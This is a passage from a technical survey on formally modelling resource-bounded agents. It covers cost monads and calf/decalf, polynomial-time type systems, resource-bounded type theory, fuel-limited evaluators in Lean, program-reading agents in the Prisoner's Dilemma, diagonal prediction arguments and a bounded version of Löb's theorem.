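In decalf, e ≤ e′ means that e and e′ have the same behaviour and that e costs at most as much as e′. Three rules govern the ordering. Every function preserves it, functions are in order when their outputs are in order on each input, and in the behavioural phase ≤ becomes plain equality. The bound for insertion sort is then the single statement

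isort ≤ λl. step^(n²)(ret(sort(l))), where n is the length of l.

(Grodin and colleagues write charge where calf has step.) This inequality also proves that insertion sort is correct, because in the behavioural phase it becomes the equation isort = λl. ret(sort(l)). For a lower bound, the sides are swapped, so a program that spends n − 1 steps and then returns the sorted list is ≤ isort.

Decalf includes an instruction flip that runs one of two computations with given probabilities. If both computations are the same, an equation removes the coin toss. In the behavioural phase, every choice of pivot in quicksort leads to the same sorted list, so the equation removes quicksort's coin tosses. Grodin and colleagues can therefore prove that quicksort is ≤ the program that spends n² steps and returns the sorted list, and that quicksort behaves the same as insertion sort and merge sort.

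A bound can itself be random. If a function costs c with probability p and nothing otherwise, applying it to each element of a list costs no more than a program that charges c a binomially distributed number of times. Such a bound preserves information that an average loses. The agent that tosses a fair coin between six candidates and seven has an expected cost of 38 steps, but a bound in decalf can toss the same coin and take 35 steps or 41. A program that always takes 41 steps is a bound only if both outcomes lead to the same action, because e ≤ e′ requires equal behaviour, and a coin that affects the action is part of the agent's behaviour.

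Li and Harper note that work on decalf's ordering has also covered state (memory that a program can read and overwrite). In that setting, e ≤ e′ means that the two programs have the same effects apart from cost, and that e may cost less.

### From the formal count to a running program

These theories could not track cost if their equations made step^1(e) equal to e everywhere. Niu and colleagues rule this out for calf by constructing a model, a mathematical interpretation in which all the equations hold. The model interprets a computation of type F(A) as a cost together with an element of A, and hides the cost in the behavioural phase. Outside that phase, different costs remain distinct, so calf cannot prove step^c(e) = e for any nonzero c.

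Grodin and colleagues build a model of decalf from simplicial sets, which are shapes made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. One program is ≤ another when a path leads from the first to the second. They show that the model's inequalities between functions from one ordinary ordered set to another are exactly the usual ones.

A model shows that the theory keeps different costs distinct, but it leaves open whether every program has a cost. Niu and colleagues conjectured that every program does, and Li and Harper proved it. Their theorem, called canonicity, covers closed computations of type F(nat), which return a natural number and need no further input. Each one equals step^c(ret(n)) for some cost c and some numeral n. The proof attaches a condition to every type and checks that each construction in the language preserves these conditions. For F(A), the condition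 is that a computation must equal step^c(ret(a)) for some c and a. If the agent returns the number of its chosen action, its answer and its cost are both definite once it has a particular list of candidates. The theorem applies to calf without the mixed pairs and with steps as the only effect. Li and Harper leave randomness, state and programs that may never stop to future work.

Canonicity is still a theorem about equations and does not describe a program running. Computational adequacy shows that a program's mathematical meaning agrees with the result of executing it. Niu and Harper had proved a cost-aware version, for a variant of the programming language Algol with while loops and memory but no general recursion. *Cost-sensitive computational adequacy of higher-order recursion in synthetic domain theory* (Niu, Sterling and Harper, 2024) extends it to PCF_cost, which adds the step instruction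 to a small language with natural numbers, functions and unrestricted recursion. The paper proves that, for complete programs of base type, the mathematical meaning and the execution agree on both the result and the cost. It defines execution by a "computational semantics", an alternative to the usual step-by-step rules.

Recursion weakens noninterference slightly. For programs that may run forever, Niu, Sterling and Harper prove that a function from costs to purely behavioural data returns the same answer at any two costs where it terminates. The theorem does not rule out a function that terminates at some costs and runs forever at others, so cost could affect whether an agent chooses an action, but not which action it chooses.

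Adequacy justifies a step count relative to a definition of execution. If a modeller writes step^5 before an operation that takes a real processor a thousand cycles, the count will be 5 in both the program's meaning and its execution as defined.

### An agent with a clock

Noninterference implies that an agent cannot use its recorded cost to decide when to stop thinking. An agent that stops when its time runs out must therefore receive its budget as ordinary data and keep its own count. None of these papers discusses agents, so this is an inference from their theorems. The action-scoring agent illustrates it.

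Writing hasty in calf would require a function, stop, that leaves a computation alone if it costs at most 40 steps and otherwise replaces its result with the first candidate. Then stop(step^41(ret(best))) would return the first candidate, and stop(ret(best)) would return the best one. But in the behavioural phase step^41(ret(best)) = ret(best), so both calls must have the same result, and the first candidate would have to equal the best. Different values of ordinary data, such as actions, remain different in the behavioural phase, so stop cannot exist when the two candidates differ.

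The agent can instead carry a number k, the steps it has left. In simplified notation, the part that runs after scoring the first candidate is:

```
keep b v k []          = ret b
keep b v k (a :: rest) =
  if k < 6 then ret b
  else step^6 (if v < value a
               then keep a (value a) (k - 6) rest
               else keep b v (k - 6) rest)
```

With a budget of 40, the first candidate takes 5 steps and leaves k = 35. Five more candidates take 30 steps and leave 5, which is too few for another, so the agent stops after six candidates and 35 steps. By induction, `keep` never takes more than k steps. A different budget can lead to a different action, but this does not violate noninterference, because k is an ordinary input.

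Niu and colleagues write programs in the same style, but to ensure that they terminate. Their version of Euclid's algorithm takes a number they call a clock, reduces it by one at each recursive call, and returns a default value when it reaches zero. They don't count the cost of working out where the clock should start. That omission is harmless in a proof of termination, but in a model of a bounded agent it would leave some of the agent's deliberation uncounted.

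Looking at the clock should also take steps. If each look at k takes 1 step, every candidate after the first takes 7, and six candidates take exactly 40. If a seventh candidate remains, the agent has no step left for the look that would show it must stop. If it reserves a step for that look, it can score only five candidates.

The agent's count can also be wrong. Suppose scoring an action takes 8 steps and the modeller corrects the step instructions to match, but the agent still subtracts 5 for the first candidate and 6 for each one after that. It still scores six candidates and counts 35 steps, but it has used 8 + 5 × 9 = 53. The modeller's proof of the 40-step bound then fails to type-check, but the agent does not detect the error. This agent is arguably closer to an embedded agent than hasty is, since a person who plans an afternoon's work also relies on an estimate of their own speed.

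In Decalf, a program can turn a budget into a cost, but it cannot turn a cost back into a number to compare with its budget. Costs form a separate type, ω, in which 0 ≤ 1 ≤ 2 and so on, while the order on ordinary natural numbers relates each number only to itself. Every function preserves order, so a function f from ω to the natural numbers must satisfy f(0) = f(1) = f(2) and so on, which makes it constant.

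Real computers have clocks, and programs often read them. A model can represent a clock as a memory cell that advances whenever the program takes a step. The clock's readings are then part of the program's behaviour, so they remain in the behavioural phase even though the steps disappear. On the list from 8 down to 1, insertion sort would leave the clock at 28 and merge sort would leave it at 12, so the two sorts would no longer be equal even in that phase. The same applies when the environment reacts to delay. The mail sorter jams if it is late, so a model of the mail hall that includes jams has to treat the sorter's running time as part of what the sorter does.

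## Can a type guarantee that an agent stays within a bound?

Cost monads and calf measure only the work that a modeller chooses to count. A modeller can avoid this problem by restricting the language so that any program that passes the type checker meets the bound. The modeller then doesn't have to place ticks or prove a separate theorem about cost. Computer scientists call the study of such languages implicit computational complexity.

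### How a recursion doubles its data

Suppose an agent plans n moves ahead, has two options at each move, and keeps a list with one entry for each plan. Every further move doubles the length of the list:

```
double []       = []
double (a :: l) = a :: a :: double l

plans 0       = [start]
plans (n + 1) = double (plans n)
```

The list `plans 10` has 1,024 entries, `plans 20` has 1,048,576, and `plans 40` has about a trillion. A single call to `double` is harmless, since it turns 20 entries into 40. The list grows exponentially because `plans` applies `double` to its own output at every step. *A syntactical analysis of non-size-increasing polynomial time computation*, by Aehlig and Schwichtenberg, opens with a definition of this kind.

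One remedy is an affine type system, which lets a program use each variable at most once. The second line of `double` uses `a` twice, so the type checker rejects it.

The rule is not enough by itself. Take numbers built up from zero by an operation succ, which adds one. The definition

double(succ(x)) = succ(succ(double(x)))

uses x only once, yet it turns 20 into 40, and repeating it produces the same explosion. The language also has to control where new data comes from, or what a program may do with it.

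### Restricting recursion or restricting construction

In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook found a way to allow doubling but prevent its repetition. They separated numbers into "normal" and "safe" ones, a distinction Hofmann describes in *Semantics of Linear/Modal Lambda Calculus*. A program may recurse over a normal number, but it may apply only basic operations to a safe one. The output of a recursion is safe. In the planning example, `plans n` is such an output, so `double` may not recurse over it.

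This also blocks insertion sort in its usual form, because each insertion runs through a list that earlier insertions built. Hofmann (1999), in *Linear Types and Non Size-Increasing Polynomial Time Computation*, proposed a system that allows recursions to nest freely and still guarantees polynomial time. It restricts construction instead. Every succ uses up a token, which Hofmann writes as a diamond. Programs cannot create tokens, but a loop over a number releases one token at each step. With d for the released token, doubling would have to be

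double(succ(d, x)) = succ(d, succ(d, double(x))),

which uses d twice, so the affine rule rejects it. Insertion sort passes, because each element taken from the old list releases the token that pays for its place in the new one. Hofmann called such programs non-size-increasing, since their data can never outgrow the input.

### Annotating variables with their usage

These languages had only simple types, which could guarantee that a sorting program was fast but could not express that it sorted correctly. Dependent types can express this, but they conflict with the affine rule, which would forbid a statement such as "for every list xs, sort(xs) is a sorted rearrangement of xs" because it mentions xs twice.

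Atkey resolves the conflict with Quantitative Type Theory, which builds on an idea of Conor McBride's. Each variable has a number that limits how often a running program may use it, and uses inside types count as 0. A function that uses its argument twice has a type of the form (x :² S) → T. If the argument passed to this function uses a variable y once, the whole call uses y twice, so nobody can hide a second use inside a helper function. The system has no annotation for unlimited use, which would bring back free copying.

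A second annotation, on whole terms, separates programs that will run (1) from specifications and proofs (0). At 0, tokens, succ and recursion over lists can all be used without limit. A term that meets the strict rules at 1 may also appear at 0, so it is possible to state theorems about programs that will run. A running program cannot use a function defined only at 0.

This closes the gap that ticks leave. A modeller can define bestOf at 0 by exhaustive search and prove that an agent's choice always equals bestOf(candidates), but the agent cannot call bestOf. It has to find the action with a program that obeys the rules at 1, and every helper function that program uses must obey them too.

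Atkey also defines a type R(A) of those elements of A that a program at 1 can realise. R(History → Action) would be the type of polynomial-time agents, and the same construction could describe the polynomial-time traders in a theory of beliefs about unproved mathematics. With R, "this problem is solvable in polynomial time" becomes the type of pairs of

- an f in R(A → Bool), and
- a proof that f(a) = true exactly when a has the property in question.

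One proves the claim by writing the program and showing that its answers are right, without mentioning a machine or counting steps. Similar types describe problems that a program can solve by guessing, and those that a randomised program answers correctly with probability at least 2/3.

However, R(A) does not supply the source code of its elements, so Atkey cannot reproduce the proof of the Cook–Levin theorem in the system. The theorem shows that a certain problem about logical formulas is at least as hard as every problem solvable by guessing in polynomial time, and its proof turns the code of an arbitrary program into a formula. Atkey suggests an axiom that such code exists, without an operation that returns it. This is the ∃ version of Church's thesis restricted to polynomial time, the version that can coexist with function extensionality.

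### From the typing rules to a time bound

The proof that typable programs run in polynomial time translates each program into a small untyped language in which every operation takes one step. It then assigns each piece of data and code a potential (m, p), where m is the size of the data that can control loops and p is a polynomial. This potential allows up to p(m) steps.

A loop multiplies the polynomial by x, the size of the input. If the body of a loop takes 7 steps, including overhead, the loop's polynomial is 7x, and a second loop around it raises this to 7x². For an input of size 10, these polynomials allow 70 and 700 steps. A program can nest loops only finitely deep, so the result is always a polynomial.

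Atkey describes two systems, which differ in how sizes combine. In the token system, the sizes of two pieces of data add up. Copying a number n is impossible because two copies would need twice the size of one. A token supplies the extra unit that succ needs. The other system takes the larger of the two sizes, so copying n needs no extra size, but nothing supplies the extra unit for succ. Every number that controls how many times a loop runs must therefore come from the input.

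Atkey proves for both systems that every typable program with an input n has a translation E and a polynomial p such that, for every n, E stops with the right result within p(n) steps. In the token system the bound is p(n + 1), because zero also uses up a token. Numbers here are chains of succ, so the input 1,000 has size 1,000, not 4 as it would in decimal.

Conversely, each system can compute every polynomial-time function. The proof uses nested loops to repeat one step of a Turing machine, the device usually used to define polynomial time, as many times as needed. With copying, loops nested one, two and three deep repeat the step 10, 100 and 1,000 times on an input of 10. With tokens, an inner loop can run only over the part of the number that the outer loop has already rebuilt, so two loops give 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 repetitions and three give 120. Combining such loops can still give any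 polynomial number of repetitions. For instance, running the double loop twice and the single loop once gives 2 × 45 + 10 = 100.

Atkey used the proof assistant Agda to check the untyped language and its step counts, the potentials, and the translations of the loops in both systems. The construction that turns these pieces into a model of the full dependent type theory has been worked out only on paper. A machine check of it would be worth having, because his 2018 version contained a mistake, which the 2024 paper corrects. The language has not been implemented. Idris 2 implements Quantitative Type Theory, but its rules for defining data are too permissive to guarantee polynomial time.

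### Every function, but not every algorithm

A system that captures every polynomial-time function may still reject most of the programs people would write. Atkey notes that when the numbers that drive loops must come from the input, a program cannot turn a list into a search tree and flatten it again, and even splitting the input into two halves is difficult. Merge sort starts with such a split. The token system is more flexible, but inserting an element into a sorted list still takes some ingenuity, because a loop over a list gives the program only the result for the rest of the list, and the program needs the rest of the list itself once it has found the right place. Schimanski, who studied the connections between two such type systems, describes the field as "a landscape of islands", each with its own restrictions and few known links to the others.

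No type checker can avoid this loss entirely, because a checker that accepted exactly the programs that run in polynomial time could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program P, we can construct a program Q that, on an input of length n, runs P for n steps and then, if P has stopped, runs for another 2ⁿ steps. Q runs in polynomial time exactly when P never stops, so checking Q would determine whether P stops. A type system can still capture every polynomial-time function, because each function has many programs and the system has to accept only one of them.

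The difference is serious for a bounded agent. A modeller who wants to study an agent that sorts its options by merge sort might have to replace it with a simulated Turing machine that chooses the same actions but takes a different number of steps. The replacement might then miss a deadline that the original would meet.

Relaxing the restrictions can weaken the guarantee. In *The Strength of Non Size-Increasing Computation*, Hofmann (2002) studied a system that allows more general recursion but still prevents data from outgrowing the input. The usual sorting algorithms can be defined naturally in this system, but it can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions solvable in time O(2^p(n)) for some polynomial p. Limiting the size of an agent's data therefore limits its running time much less tightly, because n bits of memory can pass through 2ⁿ states before one repeats.

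The types also don't specify a number of steps. That number can be recovered from the program, and Aehlig and Schwichtenberg's proof for a system of this kind yields explicit polynomials that are easy to calculate. But nobody can tell from the type alone whether an agent finishes within 40 steps. The type also doesn't determine which agent is bounded-optimal. An agent that searches for n³ steps may do worse than one that searches for n⁴, and so on for higher powers, so there may be no best polynomial-time agent.

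### Writing the bound into the type

Mannucci and Thuro (2025) instead use explicit budgets in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*. They list time-bounded autonomous agents among the intended uses, along with safety-critical controllers, blockchain contracts and machine learning on phones.

Their typing rules compute a bound b for each program from the bounds of its parts. The rules add the bounds of parts that run one after another, and take the larger bound when the program chooses between two branches. For example, suppose an agent spends 3 steps judging whether a position is hard, then 30 steps on a hard position or 5 on an easy one. Its bound is 33 plus a fixed number of steps for branching. A bound may be a number of steps or a triple of time, memory and depth, since the rules need only a way to add bounds and a way to take the larger.

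The type □ₛA contains programs of type A whose bound is at most s, so a decision of type □₄₀ Action comes with a certificate that it fits a budget of 40. This type resembles `Within 40`, which is built from the cost monad, but its typing rules account for each operation, so the programmer doesn't insert ticks.

The main theorem, cost soundness, guarantees that a complete program with bound b stops at a cost of at most b. It applies only to simply typed programs without recursion, which excludes the action-scoring agent because it loops through a list. For recursive programs, Mannucci and Thuro use Lean's own recursion and prove the bounds separately.

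Even within its scope, the theorem is false as stated. The rules count the steps in a function's body once, when a program passes the function on, however often the receiver calls it. Let g be a function whose body takes 10 steps, and let twice be the program that takes a function f and returns the pair (f(true), f(true)). If each call adds 1 step, the rules give twice(g) a bound of 10 + 2 + 1 = 13. Running it takes 1 step for the outer call and 11 for each call to g, which makes 23. The error comes from a lemma that says replacing a variable with a value never raises the bound, which is false when the value is a function whose body takes many steps. The affine rule would have rejected this program, because it uses f two times.

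The successor system avoids this problem. Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Martin-Löf Type Theory*, put the bound into the function's type, where A →ᵇ B means that each call costs at most b. Two calls to g now contribute 20 steps, and the bound for twice(g) becomes 23. The bound may also depend on the input. A function that adds up a list of n numbers has the type

Vec(ℕ, n) →³ⁿ⁺² ℕ,

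so ten numbers take at most 32 steps. If the basic charges match the earlier cost model, the action-scoring agent with one first candidate and k others gets the bound 5 + 6k, the same total that its ticks recorded.

The modeller still chooses how many steps to count for each basic operation. Mannucci and Thuro assume that looking up any element takes constant time, and give binary search a bound of 5⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 3 steps, or 53 for 1,000 elements. They note that the bound grows to order n log n if the program has to traverse the list to reach an element.

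The cost soundness theorem for this system covers recursion over numbers and lists. Mannucci and Thuro also prove that every complete program evaluates to a value of the expected form (a program of type ℕ evaluates to a numeral, for example) and that the system has a unique interpretation in every model of a suitable kind. However, their proof of cost soundness is incomplete. It uses induction on the parts of a typing derivation, but for a function call it applies the induction hypothesis to the function's body with the argument substituted, which is not one of those parts. The theorem implies that every program in the language terminates, and such results normally need a stronger method, such as the conditions that Li and Harper attach to each type in calf.

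### Two costs in Lean

Checking the proofs in a proof assistant would have exposed both problems, but neither paper includes a machine-checked proof of its cost theorem. The Lean code for the dependent system covers its syntax, substitution and typing but not its resource bounds, which Mannucci and Thuro intend to add later. They describe the machine-checking of the earlier system as ongoing.

Mannucci and Thuro do run a practical check in Lean. Programmers annotate functions with budgets, and an automatic test estimates each function's resource use from features of its code, such as the number of nodes in the expression that Lean produces and how deeply its functions nest. They acknowledge a "correspondence gap" between this estimate and the bound b in the typing rules. The estimate and the bound are separate models, and Mannucci and Thuro do not claim that the estimate stays below b. They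 use it to detect changes that make a program larger. Because the estimate depends only on the code, a function that adds up a list gets the same estimate whether the list has six elements or six million.

Their sketch of a Lean version of the dependent system states the bound for addition as

cost (sum n v) ≤ 3 * n + 2.

No ordinary Lean function can serve as cost here, for the same reason that none can count the steps of a sorting function. The sum of the list 1, 2, 3 equals 6, so cost would have to return the same value for the sum as for 6. To state the bound as intended, cost has to take the program's text as its input.

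## What is gained by representing an agent as program text run for a limited number of steps?

A deep embedding represents a program as text, which is ordinary data in the host type theory, and defines a separate evaluator to run it. The cost monad uses a shallow embedding, in which a program is a function of the host theory. Function extensionality makes some of those functions equal, but it does not make different texts equal, so an operation that takes a program's text can count the program's steps without contradiction.

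### A small language and its evaluator

A language for the action-scoring agent needs only three instructions. Suppose each candidate action comes with five figures and its score is their sum. The machine's memory holds the best candidate so far (best), that candidate's score (v), a working total (w) and the position of the next instruction (pos). All four start at 0, and the instructions are:

- add r i j, which adds figure j of candidate i to r, where r is v or w;
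- compare i, which replaces best with i and v with w if v < w, and then resets w to 0 in either case;
- goto k, which continues from instruction k.

A program is a list of instructions. It stops when there is no instruction at its current position, and its answer is then best. In Lean, with exec c s for the memory after instruction c has acted on memory s, the evaluator is:

```
def run (p : List Instr) : Nat → State → Option Nat
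  | 0, s => match p[s.pos]? with
      | none   => some s.best
      | some _ => none
  | fuel + 1, s => match p[s.pos]? with
      | none   => some s.best
      | some c => run p fuel (exec c s)
```

The first argument after the program is the fuel, the maximum number of instructions the evaluator will run. The evaluator returns "some a" if the program finishes with answer a within that limit, and "none" if it has not finished.

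A step-counting semantics describes the same runs without a limit. Write s ⇓ⁿ a if the program, starting from memory s, stops after exactly n instructions with answer a. Two rules define this relation:

- if there is no instruction at the position in s, then s ⇓⁰ s.best;
- if the instruction there is c and exec c s ⇓ⁿ a, then s ⇓ⁿ⁺¹ a.

The two definitions agree: run p k s = some a exactly when s ⇓ⁿ a for some n ≤ k.

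Many evaluators for functional languages pass the same remaining fuel to every part of a program, so the fuel limits how deeply calls nest, not the total number of steps. If each call makes two more, a depth of 40 allows about a trillion calls. A modeller who wants to express a time limit has to check whether the evaluator's fuel limits steps or depth.

### More fuel never changes an answer

If run p k s = some a, then run p (k + 1) s = some a. The proof is by induction on k, for all memories s at once.

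1. If there is no instruction at the position in s, both runs return s.best whatever the fuel.
2. Otherwise there is an instruction c. Then k cannot be 0, because the result would be "none". So k = j + 1 for some j, and run p j (exec c s) = some a.
3. By the induction hypothesis, one more unit of fuel leaves this result unchanged, so run p (j + 1) (exec c s) = some a.
4. The left side is what run p (j + 2) s computes after its first instruction, and j + 2 = k + 1.

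Repeating the argument covers any larger amount of fuel. Two runs of the same program from the same memory therefore never give different answers, although one may give an answer when the other gives none.

The proof depends on keeping "not finished" separate from the answers. If the evaluator returned s.best when the fuel ran out, the agent would always have an action ready, but more fuel could change that action. This may be the right model of an agent that must act at a deadline. The fuel is then an input to the agent's decision, like the number of remaining steps that the agent in calf carries.

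### The action-scoring agent with 40 units of fuel

For six candidates, the program has five add instructions that put the first candidate's score in v. For each of the other five candidates, it has five add instructions that put the score in w, followed by a compare. That makes 5 + 5 × 6 = 35 instructions, and each runs once. With 40 units of fuel, the evaluator returns the best of the six and has 5 units left.

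For seven candidates, the program has 41 instructions. The fuel runs out just before the last compare instruction, so the evaluator returns "none", even though the memory already holds the best of the first six candidates and the full score of the seventh.

These totals are the same as in the cost monad, but the 5 steps for a score are now five instructions in the program instead of a number the modeller wrote in a tick. The agent also cannot call the function bestOf in zero steps, because the language has no instruction for it. Lean can confirm that a particular program finishes within 40 steps by evaluating the function run.

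The definition of a bounded-optimal agent now works as intended. As with the chess computer's memory, a limit on the length of the text leaves finitely many programs, so at least one of those that finish within 40 steps is the best. None of them contains uncounted deliberation unless the modeller has put it into the language, for example by adding an instruction that finds the best of a million candidates in one step. That mistake could only be in the definition of the language, which a reader can check once for all programs.

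### Agents that read source code

Some models in game theory let each player read the other's program before choosing an action. In a shallow embedding, an agent that takes another agent as input would need a type Agent equal to Agent → Action. Lean rejects this definition, because an agent could then be applied to itself and run forever. Representing agents as texts avoids the circularity, because the evaluator can run one text with another as its input. This needs a richer language than the one above, with instructions that read and compare texts.

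A shallow agent could instead take the opponent's behaviour as a function. It could call this function but not read the opponent's program, and by function extensionality it would have to treat any two opponents with the same behaviour alike. It could not follow the rule "cooperate if the opponent's program is identical to mine", which an agent that reads the opponent's program text can follow easily.

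Fuel also lets one agent simulate another without the risk of running forever. Suppose a program M plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by running its opponent's text against M for k steps. M cooperates if the simulated opponent cooperates, and defects if the opponent defects or does not finish. Two copies of M would simulate each other forever without the limit, but with it they both defect.

To see why, let T be the number of steps M takes against its copy. If T were at most k, the simulation would run to the end. This would take at least T steps, since each simulated step takes at least one real step, and M would take at least one more step to act on the result. T would then be at least T + 1, which is impossible. So T is greater than k, the simulation ends with "not finished", and M defects.

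Increasing k makes no difference. The rule about identical programs leads two copies to cooperate, but adding one redundant instruction to either program makes them defect.

### Programs that may never halt

The program whose only instruction is goto 0 runs forever, so no total function of type History → Action describes what it does. It is still a valid program text, and run returns "none" for it whatever the fuel. The evaluator is total because each recursive call has less fuel than the last. A result of "none" after 40 steps doesn't show whether the program would have stopped after 41 steps or run forever.

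The delay monad represents computations without a fixed step limit. An element of the type `Delay A` is either `now a`, a finished result, or `later d`, one step followed by another element `d` of the same type, and this chain of steps may be infinite. The agent with six candidates becomes 35 `later` steps followed by a result, and `goto 0` becomes an endless chain of `later` steps. Joining two computations joins their chains, so their steps add up as in the cost monad. A modeller can impose a budget afterwards by looking through at most 40 `later` steps.

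As with the cost monad, two computations with the same answer but different numbers of steps are different elements of the type. To compare only the answers, a modeller has to treat chains as equal when they differ only by a finite number of laters.

### An agent that does the opposite of its prediction

Texts also make it possible to ask how much time one agent needs to predict another. Suppose agents choose between left and right, and let Q be a predictor. Given an agent's text and a situation, Q always answers "left" or "right" within t steps. Now build an agent D that contains a copy of Q. In a situation x, which is itself a text, D does the following:

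1. It makes a second copy of x.
2. It runs Q to predict what the agent with text x does in situation x.
3. It goes left if Q answers "right", and right if Q answers "left".

When x is D's own text, Q predicts in step 2 what D will do in this situation. In step 3, D does the opposite, so Q's prediction is wrong.

D is only slightly slower than Q. If Q answers within t steps, copying takes c steps per symbol, D's text has ℓ symbols, and the final choice takes d steps, then D finishes within t + cℓ + d steps. For example, if t is 1,000,000, D is 1,000 symbols long, copying takes 2 steps per symbol, and the final choice takes 1 step, then D finishes within 1,002,001 steps. So Q, which answers within 1,000,000 steps, cannot correctly predict every agent that finishes within 1,002,001 steps.

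The argument shows only that no predictor is right about all such agents. Another predictor could have the right answer for D stored in its text, though it would be wrong about the agent built in the same way from its own text. The argument also doesn't rule out predicting agents that run for far fewer steps than the predictor, since the predictor can run such an agent to the end and report what it did, and the agent doesn't have time to run the predictor. The difficulty arises when an agent tries to predict others that have about as much time as it does.

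D defeats one predictor, but a single agent H can defeat every predictor that answers within t steps. In situation x, H runs the text x on the input x for t steps. If the run finishes, H does the opposite of the answer, and otherwise it goes left. If a program q could predict H's action in every situation within t steps, then in situation q, H would run q on q, obtain the prediction of its own action, and do the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

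H needs more extra time than D because it has to interpret any text it receives and count the steps. It must also work out the limit t quickly. On Turing machines with several tapes, the standard construction takes about t log t steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the text. This argument underlies the time hierarchy theorem, which states that programs with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. The encyclopedia article *Time hierarchy theorem* attributes the gap between the two time limits to the program that simulates others while counting their steps.

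### When step counts carry over to another machine

These step counts are specific to one language, and in some languages a limit of 20 steps restricts a program very little. Suppose a language can multiply two numbers of any size in one step. Starting from 2 and squaring 20 times gives a number with more than a million binary digits, which no ordinary computer could write down in 20 steps.

Slot and van Emde Boas proposed a condition that excludes such languages. They call machine models reasonable if the models can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in space. The same problems are then solvable in polynomial time on all reasonable models.

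Forster, Kunze and Roth (2019), in *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space*, prove that L, a language with only variables, functions and applications of one term to another, meets this condition. Each step replaces a function applied to a value with the function's body, substituting the value for the variable. Time is the number of steps, and space is the size of the largest term that occurs during the run.

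It is surprising that this count is reasonable, because a single step can copy a large value several times. Forster and colleagues give a program that builds a term of size about 2ⁿ in about n steps, then discards it and returns "true". A Turing machine that wrote out every term would need exponential time to simulate this program. A machine that instead stores each value once and uses pointers to it needs only polynomial time. But the pointers also take up space, and for some programs they raise the space used from n to n log n, which is more than a constant-factor increase.

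Their solution combines the two methods. The Turing machine starts by writing out the terms. If a term becomes so large that the pointers would fit in the same space, the machine switches to pointers. The theorem covers programs that return "true" or "false" and use at least linear time and space. An agent that chooses between two actions has this form. The restriction matters for programs with longer outputs, because a machine that has to write down an answer of size 2ⁿ needs exponential time.

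A polynomial increase in steps is acceptable for complexity theory but large for an agent with a deadline. A standard example, given in the University of Waterloo lecture notes *Time Complexity*, is that a single-tape Turing machine can simulate f(n) steps of a multi-tape machine in O(f(n)²) steps. A million steps could therefore become a trillion, before any constant factor. Translating an agent's program into another reasonable language preserves the claim that it runs in polynomial time, but not the claim that it finishes within 40 steps. The small margin in the argument about D also depends on the language. A modeller with a real deadline still has to measure how long each instruction takes on the actual machine.

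### What proof assistants have checked

Proofs about program text are laborious, especially for Turing machines. According to *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026), Forster, Kunze and Wuttke used Rocq to verify a universal Turing machine and a translation from multi-tape to single-tape machines. After about 19,000 lines, they concluded that Turing machines were not a feasible basis for machine-checked complexity theory.

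Gäher and Kunze used L instead. In 2021 they published a machine-checked proof in Rocq of the Cook–Levin theorem, the result about logical formulas that Atkey's system could not reproduce because it has no access to source code. Senellart and Gnatenko describe it as the first complexity theory result mechanised for a concrete model of computation. Gäher and Kunze still needed Turing machines as an intermediate stage, and found that the time bounds added a major burden to the correctness proofs. Their work is part of Saarland University's *The Coq Library of Complexity Theory*, which also includes the time hierarchy theorem and universal machines for L.

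The main practical disadvantage of a deep embedding is that a modeller has to write the agent in an awkward language and then prove that it behaves as intended. *A Certifying Extraction with Time Bounds from Coq to Call-by-Value λ-Calculus* (Forster and Kunze, 2019) presents a method that reduces this work by translating ordinary Rocq functions into L with time bounds.

Lean has two general libraries with machine models, but both are still limited. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics, defines polynomial-time computation by a Turing machine in *Computable functions*. The definition consists of a machine, a polynomial, and a proof that the machine returns the right output within the number of steps given by the polynomial. In mid-2026, this part of Mathlib contained such a proof for only one function, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

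*Single-Tape Turing Machines*, part of the same computer science library (CSLib) as the cost monad TimeM, defines what it means for a Turing machine to produce a given output from a given input within m steps. With m = 40, this definition expresses the condition that an agent written as a Turing machine produces its output within a budget of 40 steps.

CSLib also proves that running one polynomial-time program after another takes polynomial time, which is one of the three assumptions Atkey starts from. The proof has to show that the first program can't produce an enormous input for the second. It uses a lemma that, for a non-empty input, a machine's output can be longer than its input by at most the number of steps the machine takes. Suppose both programs take at most n² steps on inputs of length n. On an input of length 10, the first takes at most 100 steps, so its output has length at most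 110. The second then takes at most 110² = 12,100 steps, so the total is at most 12,200.

Senellart and Gnatenko reported in September 2026 that neither library defines a complexity class, a reduction with a resource bound, or a completeness result. Complexitylib, a separate Lean project by Samuel Schlesinger, fills much of this gap. It uses multi-tape Turing machines and, as of October 2026, includes the Cook–Levin theorem, the time hierarchy theorem and a universal machine with polynomial overhead. It also includes a proof that Turing machines solve the same problems in polynomial time as a model closer to an ordinary computer, in which the time counted for each operation depends on the number of digits involved. Complexitylib's machines and CSLib's multi-tape machines can simulate each other with a constant-factor increase in time, so many of Complexitylib's results carry over to CSLib.

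Some parts of complexity theory also don't need program text. Senellart and Gnatenko define complexity classes by the logical formulas that describe their problems, and prove 73 completeness results this way. Their proof of the Cook–Levin theorem takes 6,262 lines, excluding general libraries, compared with 29,693 in Complexitylib and 19,658 in Gäher and Kunze's version. They caution that line counts are a weak measure, partly because the inputs and the underlying libraries differ. Their method has no cost model, so it cannot express a time hierarchy theorem or a budget of 40 steps.

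Mathlib and CSLib lack a translation from ordinary Lean functions to program text with proved step bounds, which would be their most useful addition for representing agents. Mathlib can already translate codes for computable functions into Turing machines, as Lean's *General recursive equals Turing computable* describes, but the translation's correctness theorem does not bound the number of steps. In a November discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Frederick Pu suggested embedding a small typed λ-calculus in Lean. A user could then count steps on a program's text and prove the program correct by reading it as an ordinary Lean function.

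## Does Löb's theorem survive a limit on proof length?

A proof, like a program, is a text, so a formal system can treat its own proofs as data and prove facts about them. An agent relies on such facts when it searches for proofs about its own search or that of a similar agent. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is the central result on what a system can prove about its own proofs. It allows proofs of any length, but a bounded agent can use only those within its limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version with a limit on proof length. This version holds only above some threshold, which researchers have yet to calculate.

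### An agent that waits for a proof about itself

Let L be an agent that chooses between left and right. It searches for a proof of the sentence "L goes left" that is at most k symbols long. If it finds one, it goes left, and otherwise it goes right.

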